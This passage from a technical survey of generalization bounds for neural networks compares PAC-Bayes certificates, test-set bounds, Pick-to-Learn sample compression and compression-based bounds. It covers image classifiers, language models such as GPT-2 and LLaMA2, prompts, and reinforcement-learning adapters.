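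In every case the test error fell slightly and the certificate rose. With a learned prior and the lambda objective, the stochastic network matched the 0.92% test error of ordinary training, but its certificate nearly doubled.

They also tested Bayes by Backprop, an earlier method by Charles Blundell and colleagues whose objective adds a reduced KL penalty to the training loss and is not itself a bound. With a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 70% of the data used for the prior, its test error was 15.1%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary training. This was the lowest error of any stochastic network in the comparison, but its certificate of 58.6% was by far the weakest.

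### Tightening the formula instead of the prior

In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues tried to get better certificates without learned priors. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with random priors, using three objectives. The certificate was 42.5% with quad, 33.5% with their own tighter explicit formula, and 35.6% with the exact bound, whose gradient they calculated directly.

The exact bound did not give the best certificate because the objectives used the surrogate loss, while the certificates bound the error rate. In these runs, the error rate was about 3.5 times the scaled cross-entropy, so the objectives gave too little weight to reducing errors. García-Pérez and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the ratio during training and rescaling the slope of the loss. This gave certificates of 34.5% for quad, 32.9% for their formula and 32.5% for the exact bound. When they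 also tuned the weight of the KL term, all three objectives reached 31.5%.

This supports their argument that the formulas differ mainly in how much weight they give to the KL divergence, and that tuning this weight can make up for a looser formula. But the overall gain is small, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained 31.6% with the unmodified quad objective and a network of the same size.

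On CIFAR-10, the improved objectives made a bigger difference. For a four-layer network with about 10,000 weights, the average certificate fell from 84.1% with quad to 73.8% with the exact bound. Random guessing has an error rate of 90%. A network with 316,000 weights had a certificate of 75.8%. For larger networks, the optimizer left the posterior at the prior and the bounds were vacuous. García-Pérez and colleagues describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but learned priors had already produced certificates below 20%. They attribute their weak bounds to a KL penalty that grows with the number of weights, even when the network needs far fewer dimensions to represent what it has learned.

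## Held-out test data as the rival guarantee

A certificate with a learned prior already requires reserving some data. A simpler use of the same split is to stop once the prior network is trained and calculate a test-set bound from its errors on the reserved examples. PAC-Bayes training also learns from those examples, but it gives a better guarantee only if this lowers the network's error by more than the looser PAC-Bayes formula adds to the bound.

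### A test-set bound on the prior

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior for their 15-layer CIFAR-10 network on 70% of the 50,000 training images, leaving out 15,000. Before any training on the bound, the network at the prior's centre had a test error of 14.9%. The calculation here uses that test error in place of the network's error on the 15,000 images left out. The two would typically differ by about half a percentage point.

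An upper limit alone needs only ln(1/δ) in the test-set formula. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 96.5% confidence, so δ is 0.035 and ln(1/δ)/15,000 is 0.000223. The largest p that keeps kl(0.149 ‖ p) below this value is 0.157, which gives a test-set bound of 15.7%. The exact binomial calculation gives 15.4%.

PAC-Bayes training on the same split lowered the test error to between 14.4% and 14.8%, but the published certificates were 16.7%, 18.1% and 21.2% for the three objectives. The prior network has a slightly higher error rate but a clearly better guarantee, and it needs no second stage of training or random weights.

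The KL divergence is only part of the reason. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues pointed out in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) that if the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes bound is the same as the kl test-set bound except for an extra ln(2√m)/m. A stochastic network also needs an allowance for estimating its error from a finite number of draws. With an error rate of 14.8% on the 15,000 images and a KL divergence of zero, these two additions and the division of δ between them bring the certificate to about 16.4%. To match 15.7%, the posterior would have to equal the prior and have an error rate of about 14.1%, which ordinary training reached with 95% of the data.

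Picard-Weibel and colleagues made the same comparison for 14 results from two papers by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, using the objective with the lowest certificate for each result. They used the prior network's test error in place of its error on the reserved examples. The percentage after each CIFAR-10 network is the share of the data that trained its prior.

| Data | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound on the prior |
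|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Bioresponse | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| Har | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| Mammography | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors* | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% | 21.3% | 19.7% |
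| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% | 17.6% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 19.5% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 16.7% | 15.6% |

The test-set bound is lower in 13 of the 14 cases. The CIFAR-10 rows are based on 30,000 or 18,000 reserved images, the right numbers for a training set of 60,000. The correct numbers, 25,000 and 15,000, raise the test-set bounds by less than 0.1 points and change none of the comparisons. The true gaps are probably wider, because the published certificates appear to be somewhat too low.

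Electricity is the exception, because the network seems to have learned something useful in the second stage of training. The prior's test error was 22.1%, and a certificate of 22.3% is possible only if the stochastic network's error on the reserved examples was about 21.4% or less.

In most cases the posterior can learn little beyond the prior, because a tight certificate requires a prior with little noise, and then even small changes to the weights add a lot to the KL divergence. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained stochastic networks with the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, using 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training data for the prior. The KL divergence averaged 1.62 nats. If all of this divergence came from moving the centre, the centre moved a total distance of 1.8 prior standard deviations. By comparison, a typical draw from the prior of a ResNet-18,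 which has about 11 million weights, lies more than 3,000 standard deviations from the centre.

### What the prior must already contain

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also have a theoretical objection, which concerns explanation more than certification. Suppose someone draws many networks from the prior and records each one's error rate on the examples used for the bound. They prove that, once the form of the bound, the number of examples and the confidence level are fixed, the lowest certificate any posterior can reach depends only on the distribution of those error rates. The architecture and the data affect that minimum only by changing this distribution.

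The proof relies on convexity. Among all posteriors with a given distribution of error rates, the KL divergence is smallest for one that multiplies the prior probabilities of networks with equal error rates by the same factor. Finding the best posterior over millions of weights therefore reduces to finding the best distribution over a single number, the error rate. The theorem covers every bound that depends on the posterior only through its average error and a divergence such as KL. These include McAllester's and Maurer's bounds, but not bounds that also use the variance of the errors.

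If true labels and random labels produced the same distribution of error rates under the prior, their lowest certificates would therefore be identical. A valid bound can't usually be low for random labels, so a low certificate for true labels means that the prior already favoured networks that fit them. A learned prior favours such networks because ordinary training on the first part of the data found a network that works on the second part, and the bound confirms this success without explaining it.

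Picard-Weibel and colleagues also estimate that, for a certificate of 1.5% with 60,000 examples, the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to networks with a training error below 1.65%. They compare this with an idealized prior that sorts the digits perfectly into 20 equal clusters, then labels each cluster at random. The probability that it labels all 20 correctly is 10⁻²⁰, far below that minimum.

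This requirement is much stricter than necessary because it comes from a linear form of the bound, which the paper acknowledges is loose at low error rates. With Maurer's version, the same certificate needs only a prior that gives a probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ to networks with no training errors. The theorem still holds, but the numbers don't show that a prior chosen without the data must fail.

The theorem also doesn't rule out large improvements over the prior. One example in the same paper has only two classifiers and 500 data points. One classifier makes no errors, the other is wrong half the time, and the prior gives them equal probability. The average error under the prior is 25%, so a test-set bound on the prior must be higher than that, but the best posterior has a certificate of 6.2%. Networks with random priors are similar, since nearly all the learning happens in the posterior,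 although their certificates are much higher than those of networks with learned priors.

### When data are scarce

Holding out data matters less when data is plentiful. For a network with an error rate of 14.9%, a test set of 15,000 images adds about 0.8 percentage points to the certified error rate, 5,000 images add 1.3 and 1,000 add 3.1. With only 30 examples, any useful test set takes away a large share of the training data, so PAC-Bayes bounds should have their best chance of beating held-out test data there.

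Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with 30 or 60 points on a line, each belonging to one of two classes. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such problems to turn a small data set into a classifier, in order to see how tight the bounds could be in principle. One version minimized the error on held-out points. The others produced both a prior and a posterior and minimized various PAC-Bayes bounds. Foong and colleagues then compared the average guarantees on 1,024 new problems, varying the share of points used for training or for the prior.

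The best PAC-Bayes bounds used 40% of the points for the prior and were slightly tighter than any test-set bound of the kl form. The exact binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the points for training and 60% for testing, was tighter still. But at that split, its classifier had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes one, because it had learned from fewer points. In one example with 30 points, the binomial bound was 20% for a classifier with a true risk of 8.7%, while the PAC-Bayes bound was 22% for one with a true risk of 4.5%.

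This supports the claim that PAC-Bayes makes better use of scarce data, but the gain is in accuracy, and the test set still gives the better guarantee. The PAC-Bayes learner also had an unusual advantage because its priors came from thousands of similar problems. Foong and colleagues note that test-set bounds were tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds in an earlier comparison by Langford on data sets of about 145 examples.

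Part of the disadvantage comes from the theorem's extra term, ln(2√m)/m, which is 0.08 at 30 examples. For a classifier with no errors and 90% confidence, this term raises the certificate from 7.4% to 14.5%, even when the KL divergence is zero. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes argument can be lower, on average, than the version without this term. When the posterior equals the prior, that version is the kl test-set bound, which is looser than the binomial bound, so matching the binomial bound would require a different proof.

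### Choosing between models and reusing test data

A developer can choose between models with a certificate instead of a validation set, but can also use a single held-out set both to choose a model and to certify it. If the developer trains 1,000 networks without looking at the held-out data and then uses that data to pick the best, replacing δ with δ/1,000 makes the bound valid for all of them. In the CIFAR-10 example, this raises the test-set bound from 15.7% to 16.2%, still below the published certificates.

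Reusing the test set weakens the bound more when each result influences the next model. The developer may have trained only 20 networks, but different test results would have led to different ones, and the bound has to cover every network that could have been tested. If the developer sees each error rate rounded to one of 1,000 values, there are 1,000¹⁹ possible sequences of results before the twentieth network. Allowing for all of them adds 131 nats and raises the bound from 15.7% to about 20.1%. Real developers probably overfit much less than this worst case, but the original 15.7% bound is no longer proven.

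PAC-Bayes bounds have an advantage here, because with a fixed prior a developer can keep adjusting the posterior after seeing each certificate, without a correction. This no longer holds if the developer changes the prior in response to a certificate. For example, choosing a new learning rate for the first stage after seeing a certificate makes the prior depend on the reserved examples, and the bound then needs the same correction as a reused test set.

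### Sample compression and Pick-to-Learn

Sample compression offers another way to use all the data. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced it in 1986 for classifiers that can be reconstructed from a small subset of their training examples. A support vector machine, for instance, depends only on the examples nearest its decision boundary. The remaining examples can then serve as a kind of test set, but because the algorithm also used them to choose the subset, the bound has to allow for that choice.

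Ordinary neural networks depend on all their training examples, so Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, wrapped the usual training procedure in an outer loop:

1. Start from an initial network and measure its loss on every training example.
2. Add the example with the highest loss to a compression set, which is empty at first.
3. Train the network on the compression set.
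4. Measure the loss on all the other examples, and repeat from the second step until the network classifies every one of them correctly.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, applied this to pairs of MNIST digits. The algorithm needed to pick only about 92 of 10,597 examples to separate 0s from 8s. If those 92 had been chosen at random, a perfect score on the remaining 10,505 would certify an error rate below 0.05% with 99% confidence. The standard sample-compression bound instead allows for every way of choosing 92 examples, which adds about 525 nats and raises the certified error rate to 5.0%.

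Pick-to-Learn has a tighter bound because its choices are stable. Removing any of the examples it didn't pick leaves the compression set unchanged, which theorists call the preference property. If a new example would be misclassified, adding it to the data would change the set, so the risk is at most the probability that a new example changes the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, that probability is at most the ε that solves

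C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) / Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k) = δ/N, where the sum runs over m from k to N − 1.

Here N is the number of training examples, k is the number picked, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k examples from N. For 0s and 8s, Bazinet and colleagues obtained 1.04% with a slightly earlier version of this bound.

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that the preference property alone cannot give a better bound. Their example is a rule that sorts random numbers between 0 and 1, compares each with a threshold for its position, and keeps them until one exceeds its threshold. With thresholds just above the values of ε, the bound fails with a probability as close to δ as one likes.

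However, the bound can be tight for the probability of change and still be loose for the risk. A new example might have the highest loss early in training and enter the compression set, even though a network trained without it would have classified it correctly. By symmetry, a new example is about as likely to be picked as any training example, so the probability of change is typically around k/N. The certificate can never be lower than k/N, which is 0.87% for 0s and 8s, while the test error is 0.25%.

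Bazinet and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data as a validation set, so their results can be compared with test-set bounds. The last column of the table applies the binomial formula, at the same 99% confidence, to the average number of validation errors, rounded to a whole number.

| Digits | Share of examples picked | Test error | Test error, ordinary training | Pick-to-Learn certificate | Test-set bound |
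|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 0.87% | 0.25% | 0.22% | 1.04% | 1.0% |
| 1 and 7 | 0.72% | 0.38% | 0.17% | 0.86% | 0.8% |
| 2 and 3 | 1.61% | 0.27% | 0.16% | 1.86% | 1.1% |
| 4 and 9 | 2.23% | 0.77% | 0.44% | 2.53% | 1.7% |
| 5 and 6 | 1.15% | 0.47% | 0.30% | 1.35% | 1.2% |

The test-set bound is lower for all five pairs, although it uses only 1,100 to 1,300 examples. Pick-to-Learn could have trained on those examples too, which might have lowered its certificates by up to a tenth. That would make the two bounds roughly equal for three pairs, but not for 2 and 3 or for 4 and 9. Ordinary training gave a lower test error for every pair, though only slightly for 0 and 8.

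Unlike PAC-Bayes training, Pick-to-Learn doesn't need random weights or thousands of draws to estimate an error rate, and its bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. Bazinet and colleagues also prove a looser bound that holds for every intermediate network in a run, so a developer can choose any of them afterwards. They used Pick-to-Learn to train DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, to tell positive from negative product reviews. It picked 0.8% of the training examples. The bound was 13.9%, and the test error was 5.6%, compared with a test error of 4.2% for ordinary training.

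Harder tasks require more examples in the compression set, which weakens the certificate. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet and colleagues compared several methods on ten-class problems. To certify an ordinarily trained target network, they trained a second network with its own guarantee, then added a bound on how often the two disagree. One method trained the second network on a random subset of the data and certified it with a test-set bound on the rest.

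| Guarantee for the second network | MNIST: bound on target | CIFAR-10: bound on target |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set bound, random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes, learned prior | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The test-set bound gave the best result on both data sets. These figures include the disagreement between the two networks, so they are higher than the certificates for the second networks alone. For example, the PAC-Bayes certificate on CIFAR-10 was 14.0%.

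Measuring disagreement requires images that the target network has not trained on, but it does not require their labels, so the method is useful when labels are expensive. If the labels are available, a test-set bound can be applied directly to the target. Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on about 9,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, and the target's test error was 5.8%. The same error rate on 9,000 labelled images would give a test-set bound of about 6.6%.

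## Training models that can be compressed

Pick-to-Learn describes a network by the few training examples needed to rebuild it. A more direct approach is to describe the network by its weights and count the bits. The fewer bits the description takes, the stronger the guarantee. Describing an ordinary network takes far too many bits, so researchers changed the training procedure to produce networks with short descriptions.

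### Description length as a penalty

The compression bound is the PAC-Bayes theorem with a particular prior. Before seeing the data, one fixes a code that translates strings of bits into networks, in which no complete string is the beginning of another. A network with a k-bit description gets the prior probability 2^(−k), and for any such code these probabilities add up to at most 1. The posterior puts all its probability on the one network that training produced, so the KL divergence is ln(2^k), or about 0.69k nats. With m examples, the theorem becomes

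kl(q ‖ p) ≤ (0.69k + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

The penalty is therefore roughly the description length divided by the number of examples. Here q and p are the training error and risk of a single fixed network, so the guarantee doesn't require random weights.

Suppose a network takes up 1 KB, or 8,192 bits, and errs on 2% of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Its description is 5,678 nats long, so the penalty is 0.095 and the certificate is 14.6% at 95% confidence. With the same training error, the certificate would be 4.6% for a 0.1 KB network and about 65% for a 10 KB network. The 600-unit network from the 2017 experiment takes up about 1,840 KB in the usual 32-bit format, so it would have to shrink more than a thousandfold to reach 1 KB.

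Even a model compressed to 1 KB adds a large penalty to the bound compared with the penalty for using a test set. At the same error rate, a bound from only 32 fresh test images would be about as tight.

### Pruning and quantization

Engineers already had tools for compressing networks, mainly to fit them on phones. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used these tools to obtain guarantees. For MNIST they started with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, and proceeded as follows:

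1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Prune it by setting the smallest weights to zero, and keep training so that the others can compensate. About 1.5% of the weights remain.
3. Quantize the remaining weights, which means replacing each with one of 16 values shared across its layer. Train the shared values a little further.
4. Record the positions of the remaining weights, which shared value each one takes, and the shared values themselves.

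The compressed network took up 8.1 KB. Adding noise to the remaining weights reduced its effective size to 6.2 KB, for the same reason that noise shortens Hinton and van Camp's descriptions. The bound was 46%, much looser than the bounds from 2017, but those were for a two-class version of MNIST rather than all ten digits.

Zhou and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds on ImageNet. They pruned two-thirds of the weights in MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and reduced its effective size to 350 KB. The bound on its error rate was 96.5%, slightly better than the 99.9% error rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The pruned network's error rate on validation images was 40%. Zhou and colleagues do not report the error rate before pruning, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

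A shorter description would strengthen the certificate considerably. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with 90% training accuracy and an effective size of 30 KB. By the formula above, its certificate would be about 32%.

### Training in a random subspace

Pruning starts with a large description and cuts it down. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead limited the description from the start. They wrote the weights θ of a network as

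θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random initialization and P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only w, a list of d numbers, and d can be thousands of times smaller than the number of weights. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the description needs only w.

They then quantized w, training its values and the quantization levels together, and encoded the result so that common levels took fewer bits. For MNIST, w had 1,000 numbers and seven levels. Each number takes at most log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, and the table of levels takes about 180 more. The total is about 3,000 bits, or just under 0.4 KB. Choosing the best d and other settings after training adds only 10 bits if there are 1,000 combinations to choose from.

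The table compares these networks with the pruned ones. The last column gives the training error, calculated from the bound and the description length, except for the pruned ImageNet network, whose training error Zhou and colleagues report.

| Data | Method | Size | Bound | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pruning | 6.2 KB | 46% | under 1% |
| MNIST | subspace | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | about 4% |
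| CIFAR-10 | subspace | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | about 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | subspace, pretrained on ImageNet | 1.0 KB | 35.1% | about 14% |
| ImageNet | pruning | 350 KB | 96.5% | 35% |
| ImageNet | subspace | 46 KB | 93.5% | about 73% |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks with the tighter bounds fit their training data much worse. On ImageNet, the bound improved by 3 percentage points while the training error roughly doubled. The networks also differ in architecture, but the optimization is designed to allow this trade-off, because saving a few thousand bits can tighten the bound more than many extra errors loosen it.

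Lotfi and colleagues do not list test errors for the certified networks, but a network rarely does better on new data than on its training data. The subspace networks trained from scratch therefore have error rates of at least about 4% on MNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10. They are clearly less accurate than the ordinary networks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained, which had test errors of 0.9% on MNIST and 14 to 20% on CIFAR-10.

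The subspace method also produces much smaller descriptions than pruning when the rest of the procedure is the same. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the subspace with pruning, the MNIST bound rose from 11.6% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10, they could prune only about half the weights before accuracy fell sharply, and the bound was vacuous.

They also tried learning θ₀ from part of the training data, as in the methods with data-dependent priors. The bounds fell to 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. But the best value of d was zero, so the certified network was the one trained on the first part of the data, and these are effectively test-set bounds.

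### Why memorized labels do not compress

A network that has memorized random labels cannot have a short description. Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments ruled out bounds that ignore the labels. The compression bound avoids that problem because the size of the compressed network depends on what the network has learned.

Lotfi and colleagues prove this with a counting argument. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so short descriptions can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings of a data set. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and ten classes, nearly every random labelling needs about 166,000 bits, or 20.3 KB. A network that reproduces the labels is a description of them, so it must be about that long. The penalty is then ln 10 per example, and with no training errors the bound is 1 − exp(−ln 10), or 90%, which is the error rate of guessing.

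For the true CIFAR-10 labels, the best network and the corrections to its predictions together took 8.6 KB. Real labels have structure that a network can exploit, which lowers the bound. A convolutional network had a lower bound than a fully connected one with the same number of weights. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions use, the fully connected network had the lower bound.

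Zhou and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in networks they trained without regard to compression. They could prune half the weights of a 56-layer network with almost no loss of training accuracy, even if it had learned random labels. The networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster only when pruned more heavily. Ordinary training on true labels therefore doesn't automatically produce a network that existing tools can compress far enough for a good bound.

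### The first certified language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained the first informative bounds for language models trained from scratch. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 9 billion tokens.

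The tokens in a document depend on one another, so each document counts as one example. OpenWebText has about 8 million documents. The loss on a document is the average of −log₂(probability given to the actual next token), measured in bits per token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

This loss is cross-entropy measured in bits, so it has no upper limit. To give it one, Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

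smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With α = 0.1, the loss can never exceed 18.9 bits. A larger α lowers this limit but makes good predictions worse. They chose α after training from a list of eight values, which adds only three bits to the description. The bound is then

risk ≤ training loss + Δ√((0.69k + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

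where Δ is the range of the smoothed loss, about 18.8 bits for α = 0.1. They estimated the training loss from 10,000 randomly chosen documents, which adds a small extra term but reduces the calculation from three days on eight processors to 45 minutes on one.

To get a short description, SubLoRA combines the random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method developed for fine-tuning. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a change UV, where U and V are thin matrices with relatively few entries. SubLoRA uses a random matrix to compute U and V from a short list of numbers. With 25,000 numbers and 11 quantization levels, the description takes at most 86,500 bits and the penalty is about 1.2 bits per token. Describing all 124 million weights with 11 levels would raise the penalty to about 80 bits per token.

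| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Validation loss | Bound on error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.1 | 10.5 | 96.4% |
| LoRA only | 13.1 | 11.2 | vacuous |
| Subspace only | 14.6 | 13.9 | 96.5% |
| Ordinary training | vacuous | 4.35 | vacuous |

The restriction greatly reduced accuracy. A loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 10.5 bits to choosing among nearly 1,500.

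The certified model produces text such as "its, the a more be power and". SubLoRA changed only some matrices in the attention layers and the final layer, in a small number of random directions, and left all other weights at their random initial values. The model apparently learned which tokens are common but little about how to order them. The same group later used a tighter kind of bound and obtained 11.3 bits for a table of token frequencies, which uses no context. The bound on SubLoRA's loss also remained informative when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence.

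Lotfi and colleagues also certified four larger models with up to 849 million weights, and the bounds were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They conclude that larger models are more compressible, but the evidence is weak because the bounds differ by less than 0.2 bits across the five sizes and do not fall steadily as the models get larger. However, they tuned the settings much more thoroughly for the smallest model, so better tuning might lower the bounds for the larger ones.

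### Counting tokens instead of documents

The penalty shrinks as the number of examples, m, grows, and OpenWebText has about a thousand times as many tokens as documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound in which m is the number of tokens. For GPT-2 small with 11 quantization levels, counting tokens instead of documents reduces the penalty from about 80 bits to about 2.4.

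The proof does not require the tokens to be independent. For a fixed model, the expected loss at each position is the average loss over the possible next tokens, given the text so far. The difference between the expected loss and the actual loss averages zero, whatever the earlier text was. The running total of these differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift, just as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. The rest of the proof is the same as for the Occam's razor bound.

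The resulting guarantee is narrower than the one for documents. It limits

(1/m) × the sum, over positions i, of the expected loss on the next token given the actual text before position i.

So the contexts come from the training data, and only the next token is new. If the data contain the sentence "She opened the door and saw a dog", the bound covers the model's predictions of what else might follow "She opened the door and saw a". It does not cover predictions for a context that isn't in the data. Where the next token is almost certain, a model that had memorized the text would do well by this measure.

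Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so memorizing the one that did is not enough. They estimated this variety with another language model, LLaMA2-7B, and found it greatest at the start of a text but still high later on. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models and found correlations of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with perplexity, a measure of prediction error. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they come from only four models of increasing size, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate strongly with performance.

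In some applications, the contexts are fixed. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from an existing sequence and use a model to identify plausible changes. For models trained on antibody sequences, the best bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

The larger number of examples made the severe restrictions on training unnecessary. With tokens counted as examples, SubLoRA had a bound of 10.5 bits, and a version of GPT-2 small trained with less restricted matrices had a bound of 7.65 bits. The published GPT-2 small had a slightly better bound, 7.61 bits, after quantization alone. It writes fluent text, and its developers did not train it with a bound in mind.

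Lotfi and colleagues then certified Meta's LLaMA2 models, using public versions compressed to about two bits per weight. They calculated the bounds on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 56.2% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

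The paper's shorter table gives 6.39 bits for LLaMA2-70B, but that row nearly matches the row for the chat version in the full results.

The largest model has the weakest guarantee, although larger models had lower training losses. With α = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.2 bits for 7 billion weights and 3.6 bits for 70 billion. By comparison, estimating a finished model's average loss over held-out text from 10,000 random positions would require an allowance of only about 0.2 bits.

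Quantizing after training should reduce accuracy much less than SubLoRA does, but the guarantee covers only the quantized model. In one experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models either on number sequences that followed simple rules or on random ones, then quantized the models more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the rule-based ones.

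The bounds also provide little evidence that a model uses long contexts. A GPT-2 small that could see only the previous four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits, compared with 7.6 for one that could see 1,024. Simple tables of token sequences did much worse with four tokens of context, because the tables became too large to describe briefly.

### Why fine-tuning is cheaper

A pretrained model can serve as the starting point θ₀, so that the description covers only the changes made in fine-tuning. What the model learned in pretraining then adds nothing to the penalty, as with a prior learned from separate data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The pretrained network was larger than the one trained from scratch, but its change from θ₀ had a slightly shorter description.

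Lotfi and colleagues found the same effect with GPT-2. They used SubLoRA to fine-tune a pretrained model and a randomly initialized one on two-class language tasks. On judging whether two questions have the same meaning, the error bound was 35.3% for the pretrained model and 71.7% for the randomly initialized one. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the bounds were 38.9% and 53.4%, respectively. Only the pretrained model's bounds were below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

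This saving requires that the pretrained model's training data exclude the examples used for the bound, because the pretrained model is part of the prior. That is difficult to check. Developers often train language models on text from much of the public internet, which may contain the fine-tuning examples and their answers.

### Prompts

The smallest change to a language model is a new prompt. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues applied PAC-Bayes bounds to prompts, using a language model's probabilities as the prior. A natural-sounding prompt has a high probability and therefore a small penalty. Madras, Safyan and Zhang report in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) that these bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error, but only with plenty of data.

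Madras and colleagues tried the approach on recognizing hate speech in online comments, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 150 to 300 examples. An automatic procedure repeatedly edited the prompt to improve either its accuracy or its bound. To get a better prior, they measured each prompt's probability after an introductory text. The "informative" introduction said that the prompt would be about detecting hate speech.

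| What the search optimized | Introduction | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (handwritten prompt) | informative | 17.5% | 14.5% | vacuous |
| Accuracy | informative | 8.7% | 14.1% | vacuous |
| Bound | none | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| Bound | informative | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Bound | optimized | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

Optimizing accuracy produced a long prompt listing religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. Optimizing the bound with the informative introduction produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which made more errors on the training examples but fewer on the test examples. This is one of the few cases where optimizing a bound gave a lower test error than optimizing accuracy. However, the 95% confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, and the experiment covered only one task.

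Madras and colleagues got the lowest test error with an introduction they had fitted to prompts from an earlier run. Its bound is valid only if that run used separate data.

The certificates are weak. The best one, which used 160 examples, bounds the error at 46.8% with 90% confidence. At an error rate of 11.2%, a test on 160 fresh examples would give a bound of about 17%, but those extra examples would need labels.

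### Reinforcement learning with small adapters

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives generalization guarantees for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, trained this way.

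The model's answers are random because it draws each token from a probability distribution, but the usual bound assumes that a given model always has the same loss on a given example. Zhu and colleagues therefore separated the randomness from the model. Adding suitable random noise to the score of every possible token and picking the highest selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so it can be treated as part of the data. The problem, the noise and the model together then determine the answer.

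They trained the certified model in three stages:

1. Train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary LoRA adapter. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers added to the fixed model.
2. Train a "student" with a far smaller adapter. The student attempts the problems, and the teacher's predictions provide feedback on every token.
3. Quantize the student's adapter to five levels.

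The bound depends only on the student's final adapter, so the teacher can be as complicated as necessary. If that adapter takes up 1 KB, the penalty is about 8 percentage points for the 456,285 mathematics problems and about 3 points for the 2.5 million database-query problems.

Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The guarantee therefore shows that the model learned something in training that carries over to new problems of the same kind.

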